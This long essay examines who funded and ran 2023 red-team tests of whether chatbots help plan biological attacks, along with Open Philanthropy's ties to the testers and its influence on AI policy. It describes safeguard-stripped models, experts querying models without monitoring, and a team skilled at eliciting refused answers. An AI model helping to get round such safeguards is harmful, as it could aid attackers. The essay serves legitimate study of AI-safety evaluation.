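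Open Philanthropy selected far more openly for belief when it awarded its biosecurity scholarships. It aimed the 2022 round at people whose chief interest was catastrophic biological risk and its effect on the very long-run future. Applicants had up to 500 words to explain their motives and their broader views on global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy directed people with other long-term concerns to a different program, so this was the wrong one for someone worried mainly about AI. A scholarship is therefore good evidence that its holder was a longtermist, but it suggests that the holder's main concern was biological risk rather than AI.

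Few people received the scholarships. The first round, in 2018, supported five people and cost about $570,000 after Open Philanthropy added to the original award. According to Good Ventures, the recipients included interns at Johns Hopkins and Cambridge, master's students at George Mason and Georgetown, and a doctoral student at Oxford. Three later rounds listed by Open Philanthropy bring the total to about $4.5 million. Another $520,252 for early-career work followed in January 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity Fellowships* places this funding under "growing and empowering the community" concerned with global catastrophic risks.

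The third program, a Technology Policy Fellowship, covered both AI and biosecurity from the start. Open Philanthropy set aside $2,869,940 for it in January 2022, and it placed fellows in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The first class had ten AI fellows and five biosecurity fellows. One of the five, Shayna Korol, went to NTI and in 2023 co-wrote an article with Jaime Yassif on catastrophic biological risks.

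This class became the first cohort of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which still runs the fellowship. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* describes placements of one or two years, mostly for people with backgrounds in AI and biotechnology. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reports that Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni by July 2026.

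Accounts differ on whether the fellowship selected people for their beliefs. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied screening applicants for their views on long-term AI risk. However, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* cites an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said that Horizon's founders first ran the fellowship as consultants, and that even then Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening or placing fellows.

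The biographies Open Philanthropy published of the first fellows suggest a mixture of backgrounds. Three of the fifteen had worked at institutes concerned with existential or other long-term risks. Others had worked on algorithmic fairness, consumer protection or supercomputing, and one had taught physics in Guinea for the Peace Corps.

Jassi Pannu had the most connections of anyone in that class. She was a physician and a 2022 ELBI fellow, and her placement was at the Johns Hopkins center. Before the technology fellowship, she had consulted for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and held positions at Google AI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The fellowship may have strengthened her existing connections to biodefense and AI.

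### Five careers

Rocco Casagrande, who led Gryphon Scientific, began working on the threat of biological weapons long before Open Philanthropy did. He finished a doctorate in biology at MIT in 2001. According to MIT News' *Proof of Iraqi weapons still elusive, U.N. inspector says* (2003), he ran the UN weapons inspectors' biological analysis laboratory in Iraq from December 2002 to March 2003. Much of the inspectors' work concerned equipment with both innocent and dangerous uses. A single site could make "both beer and anthrax", so they checked whether each brewery really brewed beer and whether it could also contribute to a weapons program.

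CSIS's *Rocco Casagrande* dates the start of his public-sector career to his job in Iraq, about twelve years before Open Philanthropy made biosecurity a priority. Casagrande told a Senate forum in December 2023 that Gryphon had been working with language model developers since February (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*, 2023). He already had a connection to Open Philanthropy, which had given Gryphon a $2 million laboratory-safety grant in 2020. That grant came 17 years after his time in Iraq, so it cannot explain his interest in biological weapons, but it is harder to rule out that people he met through it later interested him in AI.

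Kevin Esvelt came to the subject through his own laboratory work. His slides for a 2025 talk, *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (Esvelt, 2025), list under "Personal history/bias" three papers from 2014 and 2015 on gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population because offspring inherit them more often than usual. By March 2019, the date of the earliest dated Open Philanthropy grant to his MIT group, he had spent about five years on a technology that could spread far beyond the laboratory. The slides also call society's vulnerability to pandemics and biological weapons extremely concerning "independent of AI", which suggests that biology was still his main concern two years after the classroom exercise.

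This makes the first dated grant a poor explanation of why Esvelt worried about biotechnology. He is still not independent of Open Philanthropy, which gave his group millions of dollars.

Yassif moved back and forth between government, Open Philanthropy and NTI. According to NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, she has a doctorate in biophysics and a master's degree in science and security. Her work at the Defense Department included East Asian security, and at the Department of Health and Human Services she worked on global health security. One of her earlier jobs was at NTI. She was in the first ELBI class, in 2012, when the Defense Department was funding the program.

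Yassif's good opinion of ELBI was part of the case for funding it, and Open Philanthropy disclosed that she was an alumna. NTI, whose 2017 grant she had investigated, later hired her to run projects on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, reducing threats from powerful actors and encouraging international dialogue. NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs* records her later promotion, and she stepped down at the end of 2025.

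This close relationship between a funder and its grantee is relevant to any assessment of NTI's independence, but it is a relationship within biosecurity. Nothing in Yassif's career before 2018 suggests that AI was her main concern, although NTI now has a program on AI and biology and her biography lists work on the subject.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who now leads Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program, has the clearest early connection to AI. Open Philanthropy's page *Andrew Snyder-Beattie* says he spent five years at the Future of Humanity Institute, first as a program manager and later as director of research. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's page *Andrew Snyder-Beattie* says he advised governments on AI policy and raised more than $3.5 million for research while at the institute. He also helped develop the institute's biosecurity work and co-wrote the 2017 paper on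 existential risk and biosecurity.

Good Ventures records that Open Philanthropy gave Oxford £20,000, partly for Snyder-Beattie's research costs, after he left the director's job. He has since directed more than $200 million in grants, according to Coefficient Giving's page *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. He had already published his views before the Oxford gift, so it cannot have been their source. The order of events would be less clear if Open Philanthropy had earlier supported the institute itself.

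Snyder-Beattie is also an ELBI alumnus, so Open Philanthropy's first biosecurity officer and the program's current head both attended a fellowship that the Defense Department had helped establish. The biosecurity field therefore helped train two of the people who gave out Open Philanthropy's money. Most accounts of the network focus on the money and ideas that went from Open Philanthropy to the field.

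Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had the strongest institutional ties to AI of the five. He founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with Open Philanthropy's money. He then held senior White House roles, between March 2021 and June 2022 according to the Washington Examiner, before going to RAND. In September 2023 he joined a body that helps govern Anthropic.

Both *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* and VentureBeat connect Matheny with effective altruism. Those are journalists' descriptions, not his own, but together with his career they make him the most likely of the five to belong to the AI safety community. As chief executive, he could have affected which subjects RAND studied. We can infer much less about the researchers who ran the test, who may not have shared his views.

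### Ties to the AI companies

Open Philanthropy and the people around it also had direct ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were among those tested. The table lists the main ties, as reported by *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, VentureBeat and the Washington Examiner.

| Date | Tie | Reply or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana | OpenAI declined to comment; Asana did not respond |
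| 2017 | Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million | Levine said it was for AI safety and bought no shares |
| Until 2021 | Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board | None reported |
| 2021 | Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic | He said his aim was safety and that any returns would go to philanthropy |
| By October 2023 | Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been the roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Anthropic declined to comment on the record |
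| By October 2023 | Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, held one of Anthropic's four board seats | Levine said he had no financial interest in the company |
| September to December 2023 | Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | RAND said it had reviewed the post for conflicts and called him "financially disinterested" |
| 2025 | Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake to his charity | He wanted to avoid the appearance of a conflict |

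The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can choose and remove some of its directors, and eventually a majority of them. Matheny's term as a trustee was due to end on December 31, 2023, a few weeks before RAND published its results. In the last months of that year, he led RAND while it was testing chatbots and also had a role in governing Anthropic, which made one.

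Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic in 2023 were closer than its ties to OpenAI. The OpenAI grant was six years old by then, and Karnofsky had left the company's board about two years before it released GPT-4. At Anthropic, Open Philanthropy employee Muehlhauser was a director, and the foundation's main donor owned shares. Muehlhauser could have raised the subject of biological testing without any grant or contract. But linking his seat to Gryphon's work for Anthropic would require evidence that he was on the board by February 2023, when that work began, and that he had discussed it. The press reports show only that he was a director by October.

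Levine called the idea that money was the motive "misguided". The shares are poor evidence of what Moskovitz would have wanted a test to find, because an alarming result might have hurt Anthropic's sales or might have helped the company by encouraging rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. The personal ties are more informative, because they show that people at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic could easily talk to one another. Their shared concern about advanced AI also has an innocent explanation, since people who think a technology is dangerous may both fund research on its safety and try to build it more carefully.

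### Selection or persuasion

Shared training and employers show that people had a chance to meet, but not who persuaded whom. The list of ELBI alumni would be the same whether an AI researcher at a workshop persuaded a biodefense specialist to worry about chatbots, the specialist persuaded the researcher to worry about DNA suppliers, or both applied because they already agreed.

Ties are especially weak evidence where almost everyone has them. Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND center on biological threats and emerging technologies, told VentureBeat that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI security, so anyone who had been in the field for long had probably dealt with them. Nevo had a stake in the argument because Open Philanthropy had helped to fund his center and he had expressed enthusiasm for effective altruism in an online profile. But his reasoning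 is sound if his description of the field is right.

Suppose that half of 100 specialists in AI and biology belong to the AI safety community, and that 90% of those members have some tie to Open Philanthropy. If 10% of the other 50 have a tie, then 45 of the 50 people with ties are members, so finding a tie raises the chance that someone is a member from 50% to 90%. If 60% of the others have a tie, then 45 of the 75 people with ties are members, and the chance rises only to 60%. Nobody has published the real percentages for the people who worked on the 2023 tests, but the second case is probably closer to the truth because biosecurity had so few private donors.

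Open Philanthropy may have changed its grantees' beliefs, or it may have chosen people who already shared its views. The scholarship criteria are direct evidence that it sometimes chose such people deliberately. Its gift toward Snyder-Beattie's research fits the same pattern.

Even with selection, the money can matter, because scholarships can increase the number of people available to run a test. That is a different kind of influence from persuading an established biodefense expert to worry about AI.

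The simplest way to tell the two apart is to look at a person's work before the first grant. Snyder-Beattie's paper, Esvelt's gene-drive research and Casagrande's record in Iraq all show an interest in dangerous biology that came before the earliest known support from Open Philanthropy to the person or his group. Only Snyder-Beattie's record shows early work on AI as well. For Esvelt and Casagrande, the most useful evidence would be anything they wrote about language models before 2023, and the names of the people who first raised the subject with them.

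The scholarship applications would also be useful. Applicants in the last round had to set out their views by October 11, 2022, about seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the successful applicants already discussed AI, Open Philanthropy selected people who shared the concern. If they wrote only about pathogens and took up AI after joining the network, it is more likely that the network persuaded them, although ChatGPT itself could have changed their minds.

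Comparing ELBI's fellows with rejected applicants would help to separate these explanations, because both groups lived through the release of ChatGPT. ELBI accepted 31 of more than 227 applicants for 2023 and rejected nearly 200. Since the center presumably chose the strongest candidates, it would be fairer to compare the last few people it accepted with the first few it turned down than to compare everyone. If the fellows moved into work on AI much more often than the people who narrowly missed a place, the program probably made a difference, whereas similar rates would suggest that the fellows would probably have done so anyway. With only about 30 fellows a year, researchers would need to combine several classes to detect anything but a very large effect.

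## Who asked for, ran and paid for each test

The testers' reports and public statements are more direct evidence than their grants or careers. These sources name many of the people involved and describe the work, and two of the reports include a funding statement.

The testers used chatbots from 2023 or earlier, so their findings are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but that matters less to the question of who was behind the tests. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes a small later trial in which novices with a newer model did somewhat better than participants without one on tasks related to biological weapons, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

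### Tests for the AI companies

OpenAI said it had consulted "biorisk" experts when it trained GPT-4, according to the research news outlet Science|Business. The outlet did not report who the experts were, who paid them or what they thought about AI, and OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment. Kevin Esvelt has consulted for both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MIT Media Lab's *A.I. bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, but this does not show that he worked on GPT-4 before its release. Since GPT-4 was OpenAI's own model, the company presumably made the decision to test it, although an outside adviser could have suggested the test.

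Casagrande, of Gryphon, told the Senate forum in December 2023 that Anthropic "originally approached us" to red-team its models. This is the most direct evidence of who initiated any of the five tests. The claim is more credible because Casagrande made it in a written statement to a senator and Anthropic could easily have contradicted it, though a consultant might like to seem sought after.

Gryphon's staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, wrote several dozen questions about critical gaps in an attacker's knowledge. The questions covered the whole technical process of developing and using a biological weapon. The staff asked each question at least ten times, because a chatbot's answers can vary, and judged how accurate, detailed and useful the answers were.

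Repetition matters because an attacker would need many correct answers in a row, so a modest gain in reliability can make a large difference to the whole task. If a task has ten steps and a chatbot is right about each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, someone who asks once about each step has about an 11% chance of getting ten correct answers (0.8 to the power of 10). At 95%, the chance is about 60%.

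The models answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and some of the critical ones nearly always. One tester, who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found that the models could handle common problems in working with that virus about as well as a postdoctoral researcher. Casagrande said he was "surprised and dismayed" by how capable the models were.

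Gryphon and the developers also tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier. They used more than a dozen questions, asked 10,000 times, and the older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought the study's timing was unusual, because a year earlier his team would probably have judged the risk to be low, and a year later models that could truly help an attacker might already exist. His claim about the earlier models is based on test results, but his claim about future ones is an extrapolation. The comparison depended on the developers' cooperation, because outsiders could not have recreated the older versions.

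None of this measured uplift. Casagrande pointed out that the questions could not show whether the answers were enough to help an attacker, or whether a search engine or library would have been just as useful.

Anthropic had already published its own account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, on July 26, 2023. It reports more than 150 hours of work with "top biosecurity experts" over six months. It does not name Gryphon, but the dates fit, since Gryphon began in February and six months before publication was late January. The experts used a private connection to the model, without the safety monitoring that Anthropic applied to the public version.

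They found that the model sometimes gave sophisticated, accurate information at an expert's level, though not often in most areas. Casagrande emphasized that the models could answer almost every question at least sometimes, while Anthropic emphasized that most expert-level answers were infrequent. The two claims are compatible. Anthropic also thought that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone could. It called this effect small but growing, and expected it to become a real danger within two to three years. But it had not yet measured the effect, and a comparison with a search engine was among the experiments it still wanted to run.

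In this work, Anthropic found that changes to the model's training reduced harmful answers, and that filters made it harder to collect the many pieces of information an attacker would need. The company then used both measures in its public model.

Anthropic's reasons for testing are more relevant to the dispute than its results. It presented biology as a trial of a method that it hoped to apply to many kinds of danger. It said that better testing would contribute to "long-term AI safety" and that the research could help with later risks, such as deception by AI systems. The AI safety community worries about deceptive AI, which has little to do with biodefense, so this is good evidence that part of Anthropic's motive came from that community.

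Anthropic also gave national security as a reason. On July 21, it and other companies had promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers, including biological ones. Gryphon had started its work about five months earlier, so the promise cannot have prompted it.

Neither Casagrande nor Anthropic identified the employee who proposed the test. Open Philanthropy could have suggested it, given the foundation's personal and financial ties to Anthropic, but neither account mentions such a suggestion.

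In a second project with Anthropic, Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts to identify the kinds of misuse that Anthropic should train its models not to assist. Casagrande said he wanted to prevent a narrow view of AI safety. The experts' scenarios included damage to ecosystems, harm to ethnic minorities and disruption of laboratories. Many such harms would fall far short of the global catastrophes that most concerned Open Philanthropy.

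Anthropic probably paid, though this is less certain because Casagrande named no payer or sum. He said the leading AI companies had "engaged us to lend our expertise", and a consultancy normally charges the client that approaches it. Anthropic also says in *Red teaming and model evaluations* that it makes significant investments in red-teaming its own models. Open Philanthropy's grant to Gryphon was for a different project, on laboratory safety.

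### The MIT exercise and SecureBio's study

Esvelt conceived the study, a classroom exercise at MIT, and Emily Soice and Michael Specter supervised it, according to the contributions statement in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023).

The exercise was part of a course called Safeguarding the Future. Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four. Each group had one hour and one computer to ask chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. They could use GPT-4 (limited to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open models. The paper is based on what the groups reported at the end.

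The exercise had no control group, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is impossible to tell how much of what they found depended on the chatbots. They had already heard experts discuss biological risks, which probably gave them an advantage over a typical beginner. Soice and colleagues described the exercise as qualitative, without detailed records or repeated prompts.

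Within the hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pandemic pathogens and given the groups general information on how people obtain such viruses and who might supply materials or services. They refused only occasionally. They missed one important obstacle, and Soice and colleagues conceded that the chatbots could not yet guide a beginner through reliably causing a pandemic. Soice and colleagues attributed this more to the limits of public knowledge about pandemic viruses than to the chatbots' weaknesses or safeguards.

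The authors recommended that outside specialists in catastrophic biological risk evaluate new models before release. They also wanted AI companies to leave a small body of research out of the training data, estimating that less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, accounted for nearly all the risk. Their other main recommendation was to screen all made-to-order DNA. Esvelt had a stake in DNA screening, and some of the authors may have had an interest in outside evaluations, which SecureBio later carried out for AI companies.

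Two of the five authors, Soice and Esvelt, listed SecureBio alongside the MIT Media Lab, and Esvelt also listed the SecureDNA Foundation. Specter was at the Media Lab, Rafael Rocha at MIT's business school and Kimberlee Cordova at Harvard's design school. None of them listed an AI safety organization. Science|Business described the authors as scientists at Harvard and MIT, and reported that two US senators had cited the paper when asking the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to look into AI and biological weapons.

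The paper has no funding statement. Open Philanthropy was supporting Esvelt's group at the time with a grant mainly for early detection of biological threats, and that grant may have paid for some of the staff's time. But an hour with public chatbots costs very little, so Esvelt could have run the exercise without a grant for it. The missing statement therefore matters less than it would for a large study.

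Four months later, members of the same group published a more elaborate study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). They asked what could happen if developers published the weights of a highly capable model. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds.

The organizers of a hackathon used professional networks to recruit seventeen people from MIT and the Boston area, ranging from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released. One version still had Meta's safeguards. Other developers had altered the second to answer requests the original refused, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers, which made no noticeable difference. The participants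 had one to three hours to find out how someone might obtain a historical virus that, in the researchers' judgment, was unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today.

The researchers told participants to state a malicious purpose openly. This was central to the design because the researchers wanted to simulate a future model whose safeguards never failed. Current safeguards were much weaker, but the original version would at least refuse someone who announced they were a terrorist. The researchers could then use the altered version to see what an attacker might gain once the safeguards were removed.

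Before scoring the results, the researchers worked out several routes to the virus and listed the key information each would require. They then checked the chat records against the list. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instructions closely. The original version refused almost all their openly malicious requests, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. Nobody obtained everything needed for any route, although one person came very close. All but one participant said the altered version was much more helpful.

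When participants had missed a piece of information, the researchers asked the altered version for it themselves and got the answer each time. This shows that the model could produce the information, but not that a beginner would have known what to ask. The researchers could complete a whole route in less than an hour, but they could recognize the model's mistakes, which had wasted much of the participants' time.

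The study compared two versions of a chatbot and had no group that used only the internet, so it measured the effect of removing safeguards, not uplift. Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information was already public, and replied that chatbots make it easier to understand a complicated subject and judge whether a plan is feasible. This is plausible, but without an internet-only group, the study could not show how much easier.

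Their main conclusion was about future models, which they expected to know more and make fewer mistakes. They conceded that releasing the weights of current models arguably did not yet do more harm than good. To prevent later disasters, they proposed making developers who release weights, or fail to keep them secure, liable for any catastrophe above a certain size, and requiring them to carry insurance. The proposal covered catastrophes from any cause, not only biological ones, which brought the study close to the AI safety community's broader concerns.

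SecureBio's study also has the clearest link to Open Philanthropy's money, since its acknowledgments include the sentence "Funding was provided by Open Philanthropy." Neither the MIT paper nor RAND's report names the foundation as a funder. Gopal and colleagues did not identify the grant, but the obvious candidates are SecureBio's $1.4 million grant for reducing risks from advanced biotechnology and the grant to Esvelt's MIT group. None of the known grants to either recipient before the study came from Open Philanthropy's AI program, so biosecurity money probably paid for the study.

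Esvelt, Anjali Gopal, Nathan Helm-Burger and Lennart Justen conceived the study. Seven of the nine authors listed SecureBio as an affiliation, and the other two listed only MIT. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan called the MIT group an affiliate of SecureBio in a 2024 letter to the US government's standards agency, *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities*. They wrote that SecureBio had expanded its technical team over the previous year to study the misuse of AI in biology, because AI was advancing quickly.

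By this account, SecureBio came to AI from biology. The letter contains less about individuals, and some people who joined SecureBio's AI work may have worried more about AI than Esvelt did. The letter to the agency also cited trials by RAND and OpenAI as evidence that current models did not seem to increase biological risk significantly. Three of the study's authors were thus willing to accept reassuring evidence about the technology they had warned against, even though Open Philanthropy had funded their work.

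Esvelt helped prepare a separate demonstration in 2023. According to MIT Media Lab, he asked ChatGPT for help assembling a dangerous pathogen, put the unassembled materials in test tubes and packed them in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting on biological risks. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes Casagrande carrying a small black box of test tubes into a White House briefing on the same danger.

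The two accounts probably describe the same box. If so, Esvelt and Casagrande worked together on at least one project, and the testers were more closely connected than they appear from the list of organizations. Esvelt's group was responsible for two of the five tests, and Gryphon worked on two others.

### The controlled study by RAND and Gryphon

RAND and Gryphon set out to measure uplift directly. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes four invented scenarios, each with its own attackers, aims and resources. Three teams worked separately on each scenario, 12 in all. One team had only the internet, another also had a chatbot that the researchers called LLM A, and the third had a different chatbot, LLM B, instead of LLM A. The researchers assigned the teams at random.

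Each team had three members, ideally including a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with language models. Over seven weeks, each member could spend up to 80 hours on a written plan. Nobody did laboratory work, so the study could not test whether a chatbot would help with the practical side of an attack.

The researchers added three more teams to one of the scenarios. Members of two teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or chatbots. Members of the third were skilled at getting chatbots to answer questions they would normally refuse, but had no background in biology or operations. The 45 participants in the exercise could have spent up to 3,600 hours on it in total. Anthropic had reported spending a little over 150 hours with its experts.

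Eight judges scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four on biological feasibility and four on operational feasibility. They scored the plans separately, then met for two days. For each plan, the judge with the lowest score explained their score first, then the judge with the highest, and after the discussion everyone gave a final score.

The researchers calculated each plan's viability by multiplying its scores for operations and biology and taking the square root. This penalizes a plan that is strong in one respect and weak in the other, since an attack needs both. One team, for example, scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology. Its viability was 2.37, lower than the ordinary average of its two scores, 2.88.

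The table gives the average scores of the 12 main teams. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least this large from the internet-only teams if the chatbot had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Access | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 |
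| Internet and LLM A | 3.63 (p = 0.68) | 3.94 (p = 0.14) | 3.64 (p = 0.87) |
| Internet and LLM B | 3.13 (p = 0.22) | 2.81 (p = 0.56) | 2.96 (p = 0.25) |
| Both chatbot groups together | 3.38 (p = 0.37) | 3.38 (p = 0.41) | 3.30 (p = 0.64) |

On average, the teams with a chatbot did slightly worse than those without one, but none of the differences was significant. No team produced a plan the judges considered satisfactory. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. LLM B discussed an attack more readily, but its users lost time checking its answers. One team said its chatbot "just saves time".

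Mouton and colleagues estimated that their study, with only 12 teams, could have detected a change in viability of about one point, so it might have missed a smaller benefit. They also found that the members of a team seemed to matter more than access to a chatbot. The two teams without biological knowledge had the lowest and third-lowest viability of all 15, and the team skilled with chatbots had the highest, at 5.24.

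That high score was not good evidence of uplift either. The chat records and the team's account suggested that the team had done well by reading scientific papers carefully. The team had also finished late, so only four judges scored its plan, and they did so without the usual discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

RAND publicized the final result on January 25, 2024, in a newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* Seven weeks earlier, Casagrande had given the Senate forum a more alarming summary of the same study. He said teams with a chatbot had planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than teams without one, but the scientific side of their plans was not significantly different. He called this preliminary because so few teams had taken part.

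The published scores partly support his claim. In operational planning, the teams with LLM A beat the internet-only team in three scenarios and tied in the fourth. But their average advantage of 0.88 points was not statistically significant, and the teams with LLM B did slightly worse than the internet-only teams. For the two chatbots together, the average advantage was 0.31 points.

Casagrande may have seen scores from before the judges' discussion, been thinking of LLM A alone, or used "significantly" in its everyday sense. The published scores can't show which explanation is right. Gryphon had a commercial interest in AI companies wanting more tests, but the final report was more reassuring than Gryphon's early account, so any attempt by a donor or contractor to make the study sound alarming failed.

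RAND's report says the money came from "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" and names no donors. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $26 million in 2023, including money for research on emerging technology and for biosecurity, so it is a plausible source, but RAND could have used other gifts or its own income. The source of the money matters more here than at MIT because the study needed thousands of hours of paid, skilled work.

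RAND supplied 27 of the 45 team members and Gryphon supplied the other 18. Gryphon's staff also helped design the study. The judges included two people from each organization, a retired senior military officer, a member of a campus police department and two people who worked in biotechnology investment. One of the report's reviewers had run operational testing for the Defense Department.

None of the three authors was a biologist by training. Christopher Mouton was an engineer, Caleb Lucas was a political scientist, and Ella Guest was an AI policy fellow with a doctorate in social statistics. Open Philanthropy's AI program had given RAND money, part of which went to technology policy training, but the report does not say whether it supported Guest's fellowship.

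The acknowledgments give some clues about who wanted the research. Mouton and colleagues thanked Jason Matheny, RAND's president, for emphasizing the importance of work on AI and biological risks, and Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy, for overseeing the portfolio that included the study. Matheny's encouragement is relevant because of his long connection with Open Philanthropy and effective altruism, but it doesn't show that he proposed this particular experiment.

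The study also responded to an existing argument. Mouton and colleagues cited the MIT paper and the July 2023 Senate testimony of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the warnings and disagreements that had made the study necessary. Earlier work by biosecurity specialists and an AI company therefore helped create demand for a more careful test, regardless of who at RAND first proposed it.

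The researchers did not name the chatbots, to avoid giving a misleading impression of any one company's model. They thanked the AI laboratories that had provided secure access, but did not name them either. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic's Claude was one of the two chatbots. This would be useful to know because, in the last months of 2023, Matheny was a trustee of the body that helps govern Anthropic.

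The final table shows who asked for, ran and paid for each test. "Unknown" means that the testers' statements and the grant records don't settle the question.

| Test | Did the AI safety community pay? | Did the testers belong to it? | Did it take the initiative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 | Not established | Not established; OpenAI consulted specialists in biological risk | Not established; OpenAI presumably made the decision |
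| Gryphon's work for Anthropic | Unknown; Anthropic probably paid | Probably not; they were biosecurity specialists | Partly; Anthropic approached Gryphon and gave AI safety as one of its reasons |
| MIT classroom exercise | Unknown; Open Philanthropy was funding Esvelt's group | Probably not in Esvelt's case; unknown for the others | Probably not; Esvelt conceived it |
| SecureBio's open-weight study | Open Philanthropy paid, probably through its biosecurity program | Unknown for most; their organization specialized in biosecurity | Probably not in Esvelt's case; unknown for the three others who conceived it |
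| RAND's study with Gryphon | Unknown; RAND did not name its donors | Unknown for most; they came from RAND and a biosecurity consultancy | Unknown; Matheny encouraged research on the subject |

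## What journalists and critics found by tracing the money

The testers' own accounts leave it unclear who first proposed most of the tests. Journalists and critics instead traced Open Philanthropy's money to the people who received it. Politico did this for AI policy in Washington, and a pseudonymous essayist, 1a3orn, did it for the research on biological risk that one policy paper cited.

### Politico's investigations

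Politico published its first investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, in October 2023. It was based on interviews and documents, including web pages from Open Philanthropy and the Horizon Institute, an email from a RAND researcher and a Google document about the fellowship.

Through Horizon, Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September showed at least two fellows.

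The fellows' effect on policy is harder to determine. Open Philanthropy said on its website that they would help draft legislation, but a spokesperson for Senator Todd Young said the senator's biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy and was busy with a commission on biotechnology. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research. The offices had reason to play down outside help, but Politico did not identify a provision that a fellow had written.

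On April 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations, a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said the proposal was not yet final. In September, Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, especially those involving biology. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

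Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder had a policy interest. Two computer scientists, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, objected to the policies themselves. They thought that talk of human extinction was drawing attention away from present harms such as bias, and that licensing would protect the largest AI companies.

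Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that many of its AI policy grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden large companies more than small ones. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship pursued no particular policy and did not send fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Hiday said RAND had strict guidelines to stop any funder from influencing its analysis or results. Such guidelines can protect a study's findings, but donors still affect what gets studied by choosing which subjects to fund.

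Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune's AI newsletter, described Open Philanthropy as "covertly" wielding influence. That word fits Alstott's request for secrecy better than the fellowships, because Open Philanthropy published its grants and Horizon published its fellows' biographies. However, a senator reading a fellow's advice might still not have known who paid the fellow.

Politico's second investigation, in December 2023, examined President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October. According to VentureBeat, Politico reported that RAND researchers had been key influences on the order's requirements. Senator Ted Cruz gave more detail in a letter to RAND on behalf of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), where he was the senior Republican. Citing Politico, he wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section requiring developers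 of powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. He added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's September testimony.

Cruz's letter is a hostile source, and much of it accuses the Biden administration of planning to censor speech. But RAND did not deny contributing to the order. Its spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Fox News reported RAND's statement that its president, Jason Matheny, had "no role" in crafting the order, which could be true even if his staff wrote drafts.

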